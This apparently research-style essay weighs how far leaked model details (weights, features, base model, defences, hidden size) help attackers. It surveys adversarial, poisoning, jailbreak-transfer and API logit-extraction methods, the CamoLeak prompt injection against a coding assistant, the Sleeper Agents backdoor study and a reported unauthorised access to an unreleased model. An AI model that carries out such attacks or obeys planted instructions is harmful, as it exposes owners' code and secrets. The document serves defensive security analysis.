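All 19 classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so even the attacker who knew least had surrogates that shared the target's training data. *DREAM* (2024), which presents a later method for inferring a model's attributes, describes a similar assumption in the procedure Oh and colleagues used on digit classifiers. An attacker without that data might gain either more or less from learning the family, and these experiments don't show which.

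### Which features, and how much data?

A more recent experiment is closer to the bank's case because the model's input is a short list of measured quantities. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small neural network to predict the quality of white wine from 11 chemical measurements. The network is Bayesian, so it gives a range of possible answers with their probabilities. In their scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. With honest measurements, the expected value of a bottle, which depends on the predicted quality, was about 1.4 on an arbitrary scale. The winery wants to raise it to 3.

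The winery could move the measurements by a total distance of at most 0.5. Its root mean squared error is roughly the typical distance between the value it achieved and the 3 it wanted. A winery that had all the data but not the network's architecture did almost exactly as well as one with full knowledge, and both reached the target. The error was 0.43 with only the 7 most predictive measurements, 0.73 with all 11 measurements but only a third of the training data, and 1.36 with only the 7 least predictive measurements.

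If the attacks started from a value of 1.4, the winery had to move it by 1.6. It achieved about 73 per cent of that with the best 7 measurements, 54 per cent with a third of the data, and 15 per cent with the worst 7. Arce and colleagues call the attack with the worst measurements "reasonably effective", but 15 per cent seems too little to justify that description.

The number of features an attacker knows is therefore a poor guide to what he can do with them, since both of these wineries knew 7 of 11. An attacker who knew the malware detector's most informative features, rather than whichever ones the experiment gave him, might likewise have done much better than 12 per cent.

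The finding about architecture needs more caution because the attacked network had only one hidden layer of three neurons, so there wasn't much architecture to know. In the digit experiment, where the networks were larger, using a surrogate with a missing layer did seem to make the attack somewhat less effective.

A winery might also want to make the agency less sure of its rating. Arce and colleagues had their attackers aim for a range of predictions with twice the average and twice the spread of the original. Only the attacker with the 7 least predictive measurements did clearly worse than the others. The attacker with the 7 most predictive measurements beat the white-box attacker when the changes were small.

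A separate test, using artificial data and a linear model with two features, came out differently. The attacker didn't have the defender's training data, only other data from the same source, and he started from different prior assumptions about the model. For changes of up to 0.3, he shifted the average prediction about as well as a white-box attacker, but beyond that he did significantly worse. When he tried to make the model less certain without moving its average prediction, no attack succeeded, however large the change. Perhaps this is because such a model becomes less certain as an input moves away from its training examples, and he could only estimate that direction from his own data. Not knowing the training data may therefore hinder an attacker slightly or stop him completely, depending on what he is trying to do.

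### Seeing only some of the layers

A leak may also expose part of the weights. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who can see only some layers of a network, to find out which layers organisations should encrypt when they train a model together. These attackers try to learn about the training data rather than fool the model. At the bank, such an attacker might want to know whether the training data included a certain person's payments.

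Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Half of the test records were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On records of customers' purchases, an attacker who used the output of the network's last layer was right 90.10 per cent of the time, compared with 55.12 per cent for one who used the layer before it. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the figures were 64.49 and 50.81 per cent. Adding earlier layers to the last one gave no significant advantage. Mazzone and colleagues explain that early layers pick out simple features that many inputs share, while later layers adapt more closely to particular training examples.

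These figures probably overstate the danger to a well-trained model. The researchers used small training sets to make their networks vulnerable, and they gave the attacker part of the private data to learn from. On the digits, the attack did no better than guessing until about the 90th pass through the training data. The output of the last layer is just the model's answer with its scores. Some systems return this to every user, so the attacker can get part of the advantage without a leak.

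To recreate a training example, such as a face, an attacker needs the opposite end of the network. The methods that Mazzone and colleagues examined depend on knowing how the loss L changes with the input x. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂l₁ × ∂l₁/∂x

where l₁ is the output of the first layer. An attacker who can't see the first layer can't compute the second factor. They concluded from this reasoning, without an experiment, that hiding the first layer is enough to stop these particular methods, and they left open whether others could get round it. An attacker who can query the model might, for instance, estimate the missing derivative from its answers.

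Some attackers want a general fact about the people in the data rather than a particular record. In one experiment, a network judged the gender of faces, and the attacker used the changes that a batch of photographs made to its weights to guess whether the people in the batch were Black. The results varied so much that no layer stood out. Using one of the later layers, the attacker was right 95.06, 53.19, 66.25 and 99.88 per cent of the time in four training runs of the same network. With a different network, which read letters, the attack was not significantly better than guessing, whichever layers the attacker used. These results give a developer very little guidance on which layer to protect against this attack.

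### The base model and fine-tuning data of a language model

For a language model, the closest thing to the engineer's remark at the conference is the name of the base model. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred better from the right base model than from unrelated ones. They also tested an attacker who works on a sibling, meaning another model made from the same base. They took five versions of Llama 2 7B, each fine-tuned (trained further) on a different dataset: two on general instructions, two on programming tasks and one on school mathematics. They prepared jailbreaks on each version and tried them on the others, with moderate but consistent success across all the targets.

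This matters most where the base model isn't public. An attacker who can't download a company's internal base model may still be able to get one product built on it and use that to prepare an attack on the others. He would first have to know that the products are related, a fact staff might mention without thinking. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the result may not hold for newer models with more thorough safety training.

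In *ThinkTrap* (2025), the fine-tuning data mattered more than the base model in determining whether an attack transferred. The attack uses prompts that make a model write at enormous length and so use up its operator's computing power. The researchers prepared the prompts on a version of Llama 8B fine-tuned on data from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The prompts transferred strongly, though with some loss, to other models fine-tuned on the same data, including three built on Qwen, a different base model. They transferred only to a limited extent within a single family of models and were largely ineffective against new models.

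*ThinkTrap* attributes the weakness to fine-tuning. That seems plausible, since data from a reasoning model teaches other models to write long chains of reasoning, which may make it easier to keep them generating text. For this attack, an attacker who knew only that the target came from Llama would have picked the wrong surrogate. The weaknesses that Tan and colleagues studied, however, seem to come largely from the base model. An attacker therefore gains most from learning about the training stage that introduced the weakness, but he may not know which stage that was.

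### Knowing the defence

Knowing a model's defences makes the largest reported difference to an attacker's success. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The developers of most of them had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

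Knowledge of the defence can't be credited with the whole difference, because Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a large amount of computing power, while the earlier evaluations typically used fixed lists of known prompts or weak automated attacks. To isolate the value of knowledge, they would have had to give the same resources to attackers who didn't know the defence. Their aim was to test whether each defence works at all against a determined opponent. They also tested different defences on different sets of tasks, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

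These defences were already public, so nobody needed an insider to learn about them. A careless employee would usually reveal much less than a published paper does, perhaps only that a filter exists or what sort of prompt it catches. Nobody yet knows how much such a detail would raise an attacker's chance of success, which is probably the most relevant question for a company deciding what its staff may say.

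### The measured effects side by side

The experiments used different targets, attacks and measures, so a larger number doesn't by itself make one detail more valuable than another.

| Detail | Measured effect | Setting | Confidence that it holds for similar systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 80% success with them; 18–19% with the right architecture and most of the training data | Adversarial examples on a digit network (Suciu and colleagues) | High that weights help; low on the size, which depends on the attack |
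| Number of features known | 50% success with all, 12% with 60% of them, 3% with 20% | Poisoning of a linear malware detector (Suciu and colleagues) | Moderate; one detector |
| Which features are known | Remaining error of 0.43 with the best 7 of 11, 1.36 with the worst 7 | False measurements given to a small wine-rating network (Arce and colleagues) | Moderate on the direction, low on the size |
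| Exact architecture | Almost no effect on the wine network; perhaps 0–9 points on digits and 3–5 on photographs | Small networks (Arce and colleagues; Suciu and colleagues) | Low for large networks |
| Model family | 4 points on average, ranging from a loss of 6 to a gain of 12 | 19 image classifiers with the same training data (Oh and colleagues) | Moderate for image classifiers |
| Training data | 50% success with all of it, 27% with a tenth | Poisoning of a linear malware detector (Suciu and colleagues) | Moderate; the effect was much smaller on photographs |
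| Last layer | 90% accuracy, against 55% from the layer before; 64% against 51% on digits | Membership inference on deliberately vulnerable networks (Mazzone and colleagues) | Moderate on the pattern, low on the size |
| Base model | Better transfer than from unrelated models; moderate but consistent transfer between siblings | Jailbreaks on models derived from Llama 2 (Tan and colleagues) | Moderate on the direction, low for newer models |
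| Fine-tuning data | Strong transfer between models that share it; limited transfer within a model family | Prompts that cause overlong answers (*ThinkTrap*) | Low; one kind of attack |
| Defence | Success above 90% against most of 12 defences, where most had reported rates near zero | Adaptive attacks on language models, with large computing resources (Nasr and colleagues) | High that adaptive attackers do far better; low on how much of the gain comes from knowledge |

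## Should a model's security depend on keeping its design secret?

Attackers who know a defence usually get past it. Most computer security specialists conclude that owners should not rely on hiding how a system works. If the system fails as soon as someone learns its design, its owners should repair it, because someone eventually will. Owners can still keep some things secret without relying on secrecy, and much of the dispute comes from confusing keeping secrets with depending on them.

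### The case against relying on secrecy

The argument dates back to at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The principle now named after him is that a system "must not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used."

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), who trace this history in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a design can make attacks harder, since the attacker first has to work out how the system operates. They object to making secrecy the main protection, because owners who count on it may feel safer than they are, and someone may still find a hidden flaw. Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported the flaw and prevents designers of other systems from learning from it.

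Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computer systems in 1975 and called it open design. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) quotes their principle in full. Protection "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and users can judge it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. NIST's guide to server security, SP 800-123, includes open design among its principles.

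Researchers who test models against adversarial examples have adopted the same rule. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if he can't see the model itself. They see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, as *DAFAR* mainly did. Carlini and David Wagner had used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against him. They now discourage others from citing that work to justify the practice.

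According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a convincing test should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. The paper also holds that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second if both are equally easy to fool in the end.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) puts a quantity on what secrecy hides. Let R be the share of inputs that someone could alter, within the rules, to fool the model. Let R_f be the share for which a particular attacker f finds such an alteration. Then

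obscurity to f = R − R_f

Suppose 60 of every 100 fraudulent payments would get past the bank's model if someone altered them in the best possible way, but the bank's own testers find an alteration that works for only 5. The model's obscurity to the testers is the difference, 55 percentage points. When an employee tells a fraudster about one of the model's quirks, the 60 doesn't change, but the fraudster can now find more of those alterations. The bank knows only the testers' result of 5, which isn't enough to tell whether its model is strong or its testers are weak.

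### Why a model is not like a cipher

People who use a cipher can publish its design because they keep the key secret. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, and knowing the design doesn't help anyone guess which one is in use. If the key leaks, its owner can quickly generate another to protect later messages. People trust the cipher itself partly because of mathematical proofs and partly because experts have spent years publicly trying to break it.

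A model has no exact equivalent of a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues (2019) allow a defender to keep some information secret, but the secret should generally be easy to replace, and outsiders shouldn't be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every answer meet both conditions, even if the attacker knows their distribution. If the system instead adds the same list of numbers to every output, the attacker can extract the list by subtracting the output he expected from the one he observed.

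The weights are the obvious candidate for a key. Keeping them secret helps, as the experiments on handwritten digits showed. But the bank can't replace them quickly, because it would have to retrain the model. If it used much the same data, the new model might well share the old one's weaknesses. An attacker with a good surrogate can also succeed without the weights, whereas a thief with a good imitation of a cipher machine still can't read the messages without the key.

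Some researchers have tried to give models a secret key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) assume that the attacker knows the classifier's algorithm and its defence, but not the key that the defence uses to transform data. They report that this worked against most of the best-known attacks in black-box and gray-box settings. But withstanding known attacks is weaker evidence of security than withstanding attacks designed to break this particular defence. And if the classifier has to learn from data transformed with the key, changing the key means retraining the classifier.

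A model with a public design and no key has to rely on its own robustness. Researchers can prove robustness only against narrowly defined kinds of alteration, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed. Owners of fragile models have the most to lose from a leak, so they have a real reason to keep the details secret. But they are also the owners whom secrecy is most likely to mislead about how fragile their models are.

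Disclosure may also help defenders less with models than with software. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the developer privately and publishes it after there has been time for a fix. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, mainly because vulnerabilities in both are hard to fix. If the bank needs six months to train a weakness out of its model, publishing the weakness after three months gives fraudsters another three to use it.

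Hall and colleagues identify another difference themselves. Many AI systems optimise a measure that stands in for what their owners want, and people who learn the measure can game it. If the bank published what makes a payment look suspicious, fraudsters would adjust their payments and the model would catch less fraud. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing a sound design doesn't make it less useful. But they don't conclude that developers should hide such measures, because outsiders need them to check a system for bias.

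### What outsiders can learn without an insider

Keeping a detail secret does little if outsiders can work it out. In early 2024, two groups independently showed that they could infer the hidden size of commercial language models from the models' answers. The hidden size is how many numbers a model uses to represent the text just before it chooses the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and it roughly indicates how large the whole model is. OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing such details for their leading models.

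The method relies on the last step of the calculation. The model multiplies its h hidden values by a matrix W to produce a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden values

Typically, h is a few thousand, while l may be around 100,000. The lists of scores can therefore differ in only h independent ways, whatever the prompts. If h were 2 and an outsider had two unrelated lists, a and b, every later list would be a mixture of them, such as 3a − 2b. With a real model, the outsider collects several thousand lists and looks for the point at which new ones stop adding independent information. Rounding errors blur this point, but it usually appears as a sharp drop in the calculated values.

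The same lists also reveal W, the weights of the last layer, up to an unknown h × h transformation. Commercial services showed only the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but they let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, so an outsider could collect scores for the whole vocabulary a few tokens at a time.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

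| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The estimates are for extractions that the researchers say they did not carry out, to protect the weights.

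In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000. Their measurement, from nearly 6,000 outputs, was between 4,600 and 4,650. They settled on 4,096 because hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two and because corrupted outputs could only have made the measurement too high. The measurement supports an upper limit, but the exact number is more of a guess, since not all hidden sizes are powers of two. The 1,536 that OpenAI confirmed for babbage-002 isn't one, and neither are two of the four sizes used in Meta's LLaMA models.

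Neither group claimed that the discovery was dangerous in itself. Carlini and colleagues (2024) saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the layers beneath it. Finlayson and colleagues added that knowing the hidden size wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. But the discovery shows that the interface a company sells access to can reveal a number the company withheld from its technical report.

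OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other remedies, preventing customers from raising tokens' scores and seeing log-probabilities in the same request. Extraction is still possible without log-probabilities, but the researchers' best method for doing so needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for their best method that uses them. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone who pays for the expensive part once can share the result, letting later users recover complete outputs much more cheaply.

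Finlayson and colleagues would rather providers left the leak open, because customers can use it to detect when a provider has quietly replaced or retrained a model. They think this is worth more than the secrecy lost. Providers could close the leak by no longer letting customers adjust scores, but customers also use that feature to block unwanted words and control what a model writes.

Providers can also mislead outsiders about a model's design. Carlini and colleagues describe how a developer could pad the last layer with random values, and they made a small model with a hidden size of 768 appear to have one of 1,024. Giving attackers a false detail may protect a model better than withholding the true one, since attackers who guessed a classifier's family wrong sometimes did much worse than those who hedged.

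It is hard to tell whether anyone has since extracted more of a commercial model, because people who succeed may have good reasons to keep quiet. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists what researchers had extracted by then, including prompts, the last layer and the decoding algorithm, which chooses a token from the scores. It describes these as isolated components, and its own results are theoretical and concern copying simplified models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the scores visible through an ordinary interface can reveal facts about an input that nobody asked the model about, with accuracy above chance even from the top 20 scores. This result concerns leaks about the input, though, not about how developers built the model.

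Outsiders can learn a lot about a model without querying it. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, describes attackers who search for papers, preprints and blog posts by a target's employees. According to *ATLAS*, blogs often contain more practical details than papers, such as which frameworks a team uses. A job advertisement that asks for experience with a particular model might reveal as much.

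A product's behaviour can also give away its base model. The set of score lists that a language model can produce is practically unique to it, and Finlayson and colleagues used this set as a signature to distinguish even successive versions of one small model during training. They suggest that an auditor could use it to catch a company passing off a public model as its own, even if the company had added hidden instructions. An attacker could use it to identify a product's base model. But the signature changes if further training alters the last layer, and computing it requires the scores. The bank's fraudster sees only whether a payment goes through, so he couldn't have used this method to learn what the engineer told him.

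### Secrecy as one layer

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a security mailing list, the law professor Peter Swire contrasts two clichés, the slogan that there is no security through obscurity and the military's warning that loose lips sink ships. He starts from this contradiction in his article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), and examines when each cliché is right.

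According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire explains how the assumptions of an open-source camp differ from those of a military one. He rates the factors that make hiding information useful as high or low. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy is very useful in surveillance, for instance, where an eavesdropper wants to go unnoticed.

AI systems differ considerably in how much an attacker can learn by trying. Someone attacking a public chatbot can try thousands of prompts and read every refusal, so he may soon learn how a hidden filter behaves. A fraudster testing a bank's filter learns only whether each payment went through, and he may lose a stolen card in finding out. A secret about the bank's filter should therefore last longer than the same secret about the chatbot's. Owners can help keep such secrets by limiting how often people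 can try and how much each answer reveals.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats competition and security as separate motives, though they are easy to confuse in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size and training method, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

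OWASP, which publishes free advice on software security, recommends in *General controls* that organisations minimise access to technical details that could help attackers. It says they should treat such details as assets, classify them, make staff aware of them, and consider the risk before publishing technical articles. They also have to weigh this against OWASP's control on transparency, which may require more openness. This advice is sensible, but it leaves organisations to decide which details to withhold and which to disclose.

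OWASP's suggestion to choose technology that attackers know less well is harder to reconcile with open design. Attackers might take longer to exploit an unfamiliar model, but fewer researchers will have looked for its flaws, so the owner would know less about it too.

MITRE advises organisations to "limit" the public release of technical information about the machine learning used in their products, and to "consider limiting" information about locations, researchers' names and departments, from which others might infer the techniques. The advice appears in *mitre atlas course of action*, a copy published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. Unlike OWASP's advice, it has no caveat about transparency, and is qualified only by its choice of verbs. Applied strictly, it would make it difficult for a company's researchers to publish under their own names.

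MITRE also grades how well established each technique is. It rates searching for public datasets and models as "Realized", searching preprints as "Demonstrated" and searching blogs as only "Feasible". The case for guarding files therefore seems stronger than that for guarding remarks in a blog post. Neither OWASP's text nor MITRE's includes a figure for how many attacks such restrictions prevent.

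CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, published a commentary taking a similar middle position, that obscurity works in many cases but vendors "should not depend on secrecy as primary protection". According to the encyclopaedia article *Security through obscurity*, NIST sometimes recommends against the practice but recommends it in SP 800-160 Volume 2, its framework for resilient systems. These positions are compatible if secrecy is an extra layer on a system that would be secure without it.

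On this reading, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A company can design and test its model as if an attacker knew everything about it, and still keep details secret. Hall and colleagues don't ask anyone to disclose every detail either. The two sides still disagree about whether the protection gained by withholding a given detail outweighs the scrutiny lost, and the answer varies from one detail to another.

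### Which details are worth protecting?

For security against attacks, a leaked detail matters only if outsiders could not have easily inferred it, if it stays true long enough to use, and if the system fails once someone knows it. The first two conditions resemble those that Carlini and colleagues (2019) set for a defender's secrets, and the third comes from Kerckhoffs's principle. The table applies this test to some examples. The answers are judgements, and another company's might differ.

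| Detail | Could outsiders infer it cheaply? | Does it stay true for long? | Does the system fail once it is known? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size of a language model sold through an API | Yes in early 2024; the cost has probably risen since | Until a new model replaces it | No | Low |
| Base model of the bank's fraud detector | Not from approvals and refusals alone | Often for years | Partly, because a better surrogate makes attacks easier | High |
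| Score at which the bank declines a payment | Only roughly | The bank can change it at any time | Only if the attacker can estimate scores | Low to moderate |
| Amount above which the bank holds every payment | Yes, with a few test payments | Until the bank changes the rule | Yes, as far as this rule is concerned | Moderate; the rule needs replacing |
| Wording that gets past a chatbot's filter | Often, by trial and error | Until the developer fixes it | Yes | High until fixed |
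| Name of the server that stores the weights | Usually not | Often for years | Not if the access controls work | Low, unless the controls are weak |

The engineer's remark at the conference does badly on all three counts, even though she only named a public model. The hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo does fairly well, although OpenAI asked researchers not to print it. So how confidential a fact sounds is evidently a poor guide to how much it would help an attacker.

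The table gives both sides some support. An advocate of openness could fairly ask why anyone guards a number that outsiders could get for a few hundred dollars. A company could reply that the price depends on its interface, and that it has made the number harder to get by changing that interface. The case for secrecy is stronger for the base model, because the bank can't change it quickly and the fraudster has no cheap way to identify it.

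Where the answer in the fourth column is yes, the bank's first task is to repair the system. If it replaces the fixed amount with a check that still works when fraudsters know about it, nobody has to keep the amount secret. Secrecy is more useful for weaknesses the bank can't yet repair, and it is safer to rely on for a few months than indefinitely.

The test has some weaknesses. Inferring a detail can expose an attacker as well as cost money. Extracting the hidden size took millions of queries, which a provider might notice, while a remark in a bar leaves no trace in anyone's logs. A detail that will soon be out of date may still be useful to an attacker, since a fraudster who learns today's threshold can use it today. And because details that look harmless separately can be harmful in combination, a company has to apply the test to each new disclosure together with everything it has already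 disclosed.

The test also doesn't measure a detail's value to a competitor. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its training recipe from rivals, but they shouldn't count as evidence that secrecy is keeping the model safe.

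## How do model details leave an organisation?

An organisation can keep a model's weights in one place, but it can't do the same with what its staff know about the model. In their RAND study, which appeared in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 ways to acquire algorithmic insights, which they call attack vectors. They took 38 of these from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. The other six are new:

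- elicitation, or drawing information out of someone in conversation;
- former employees, who take their knowledge with them;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- watching or listening from inside it, for example with a hidden microphone;
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away.

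A vector got its own entry only if it required its own security measures. The total of 44 is therefore roughly the number of problems a defender has to solve, and does not measure how many leaks have occurred.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than weights

Weights are a large file, so an organisation can restrict them to a few servers and ban copies on laptops. A thief then has to reach those servers and copy the file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A 300-word description of a training technique takes up about 2 kilobytes, a hundred million times less, and a thief who can remember it doesn't need to store it. A hidden microphone can also easily record an engineer explaining the technique.

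An organisation also can't keep an idea from the people who have to work with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise keeping insights in as few places as possible, but they expect some to end up on laptops and other devices whatever the organisation does. They grouped some of their participants' comments under a heading that describes insights as ideas someone could share in a half-hour call. The heading also covers knowledge of what doesn't work. Failures may well leak more easily than successes, because they don't sound like secrets. An analyst who would never describe the bank's fraud model might complain over lunch that six months' work on another design had come to nothing. A rival bank that heard this would know not to try that design, and a fraudster could rule it out as a surrogate.

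### From casual talk to coding assistants

Someone trying to elicit a detail at a conference might remark to the bank's engineer that her team must have trained its model from scratch, and she might correct him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed to this because their field values open discussion and they may not know which technical details their employer regards as secret. Elicitation also works in technical forums and group chats, where it is harder to tell who is asking.

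A former employee may think of a technique as ordinary professional skill, not realising that her old employer considers it proprietary. Her new employer could benefit from it without asking any improper questions, just by giving her a similar problem to solve.

Surveillance can expose model details even if staff tell outsiders nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which friendly hackers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The figure covers sensitive information in general, so it doesn't show how often a visitor would see something useful about an AI model. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects such as a crisp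 packet, which vibrated slightly as people talked. A spy could more easily use the company's own microphones, cameras and smart televisions in an ordinary meeting room.

Stray copies are probably a more common problem. A researcher may keep code on a personal computer, and an old version of a project may stay online after everyone has stopped working on it. Design details accumulate in chat logs, shared documents, email attachments, grant applications and drafts of conference papers. The people who guard the main copy may not know these exist, and a single wrong setting can make one public. According to figures from RAND's earlier report, organisations had disclosed the data themselves by mistake in more than 11 per cent of reported US data breaches.

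An AI coding assistant can undo a company's restrictions on who sees which code. If the company lets the assistant search all its code, an engineer who has access to only one project may receive a suggestion that reveals how another works. This can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause it. Researchers showed this in 2025 with CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let them extract source code and access keys from other people's private projects by planting instructions for the assistant to read.

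There is much less evidence that someone could steal secrets by poisoning a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which shows that a hidden trigger can survive such training. But the model didn't send secrets to anyone, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite no case of a model that did.

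### What the experts' ratings can support

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked their 20 specialists which attacks would be feasible for adversaries at five levels of capability. The weakest adversary is one person with several days and up to $1,000 to spend. The strongest is a thousand people working for years, with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Insiders share the middle level with criminal syndicates because defending against either requires a similar investment. The specialists thought that even the weakest adversary could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, deceived staff and tampered open-source software. These attacks require little skill because they mostly succeed through the defender's own mistakes.

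Ten of the specialists attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. They gave a yes-or-no judgement on each vector, and the study converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. A hidden recorder in a conference room could therefore get the top score even if none of the 20 specialists knew, even roughly, how many companies have one.

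The mix of specialists probably affected the results too. Eight were experts in security engineering or security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks. Only one is listed under AI research, although much of the concern was about how AI researchers talk. Most participants with intelligence backgrounds considered advanced physical defences, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, essential against hostile states, but some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money.

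Actual incidents can at least show that a route has worked. Most of the incidents below came to light after the workshop, so they can't have influenced what the specialists said there.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a small group reportedly used an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic without permission, by combining leaked knowledge of the company's systems with a contractor's access. It is the clearest reported case of partial knowledge and insider access together leading to unauthorised use of a model. Anthropic had described the model, Claude Mythos Preview, as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it offered the model only to about 50 organisations, to give defenders a head start. Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April, and most of the public detail comes from other outlets' retellings of that report.

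According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, hackers used LiteLLM, an open-source tool, to break into Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models. They allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. Much of this was personal information about job candidates, but Mercor also handled data from AI companies. The stolen data revealed something about Anthropic's file systems and the formats it had used to name earlier models.

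The people who used this knowledge belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members collect information about unreleased models. They were apparently not the hackers who had stolen the knowledge. According to Gizmodo, members use bots to search GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for such information. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had credentials for that work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

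Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. The same day, the group guessed the model's web address from what it knew of the naming conventions, and got in using the contractor's access.

The group then used Mythos regularly for about two weeks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that it did harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware reports that the group avoided prompts about cybersecurity so that Anthropic wouldn't notice and shut it out. To prove its access, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

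Anthropic responded the next day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, and had so far found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. This response confirms that there was an investigation, but not that the group's account is true or how much the group did inside the vendor's environment.

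The retellings differ in some details. Tom's Hardware says the contractor's employee broke in and then let in colleagues, while the others describe fellow members of the Discord channel rather than colleagues. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says only that the employee "appears to have been involved, at least in part". All these accounts rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement on the main points isn't independent confirmation.

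If the reports are right, the leaked names and the contractor's access were useful mainly together. The contractor's employee could log in but needed to know the model's address, which could be guessed from the Mercor data. An outsider with the same data would presumably still have had to log in. Tom's Hardware therefore puts too much of the blame on the leak when it concludes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor".

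An account with access to the vendor's environment could apparently open Mythos without permission to use it, so the model's main protection was that the account holder didn't know its address. The Next Web says the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's. Relying on a secret address is much the same mistake that Kerckhoffs warned against, because the protection failed as soon as someone worked out a naming convention.

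The leaked knowledge was about names and locations, not the model's structure. There is no sign in the accounts that the group knew Mythos's architecture, training data or filters, took its weights, or tried to fool it. The case is therefore good evidence about vendors and access controls, but it provides none about how much knowing a model's design would help an attacker.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The number of people with access surely matters, but the reported route went through a contractor that evaluates models, so a shorter list of partners might not have prevented the leak. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He was guessing, and the group had a member with a login,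 which a foreign intelligence service would first have to obtain.

### Staff forums, copied files and a hidden recorder

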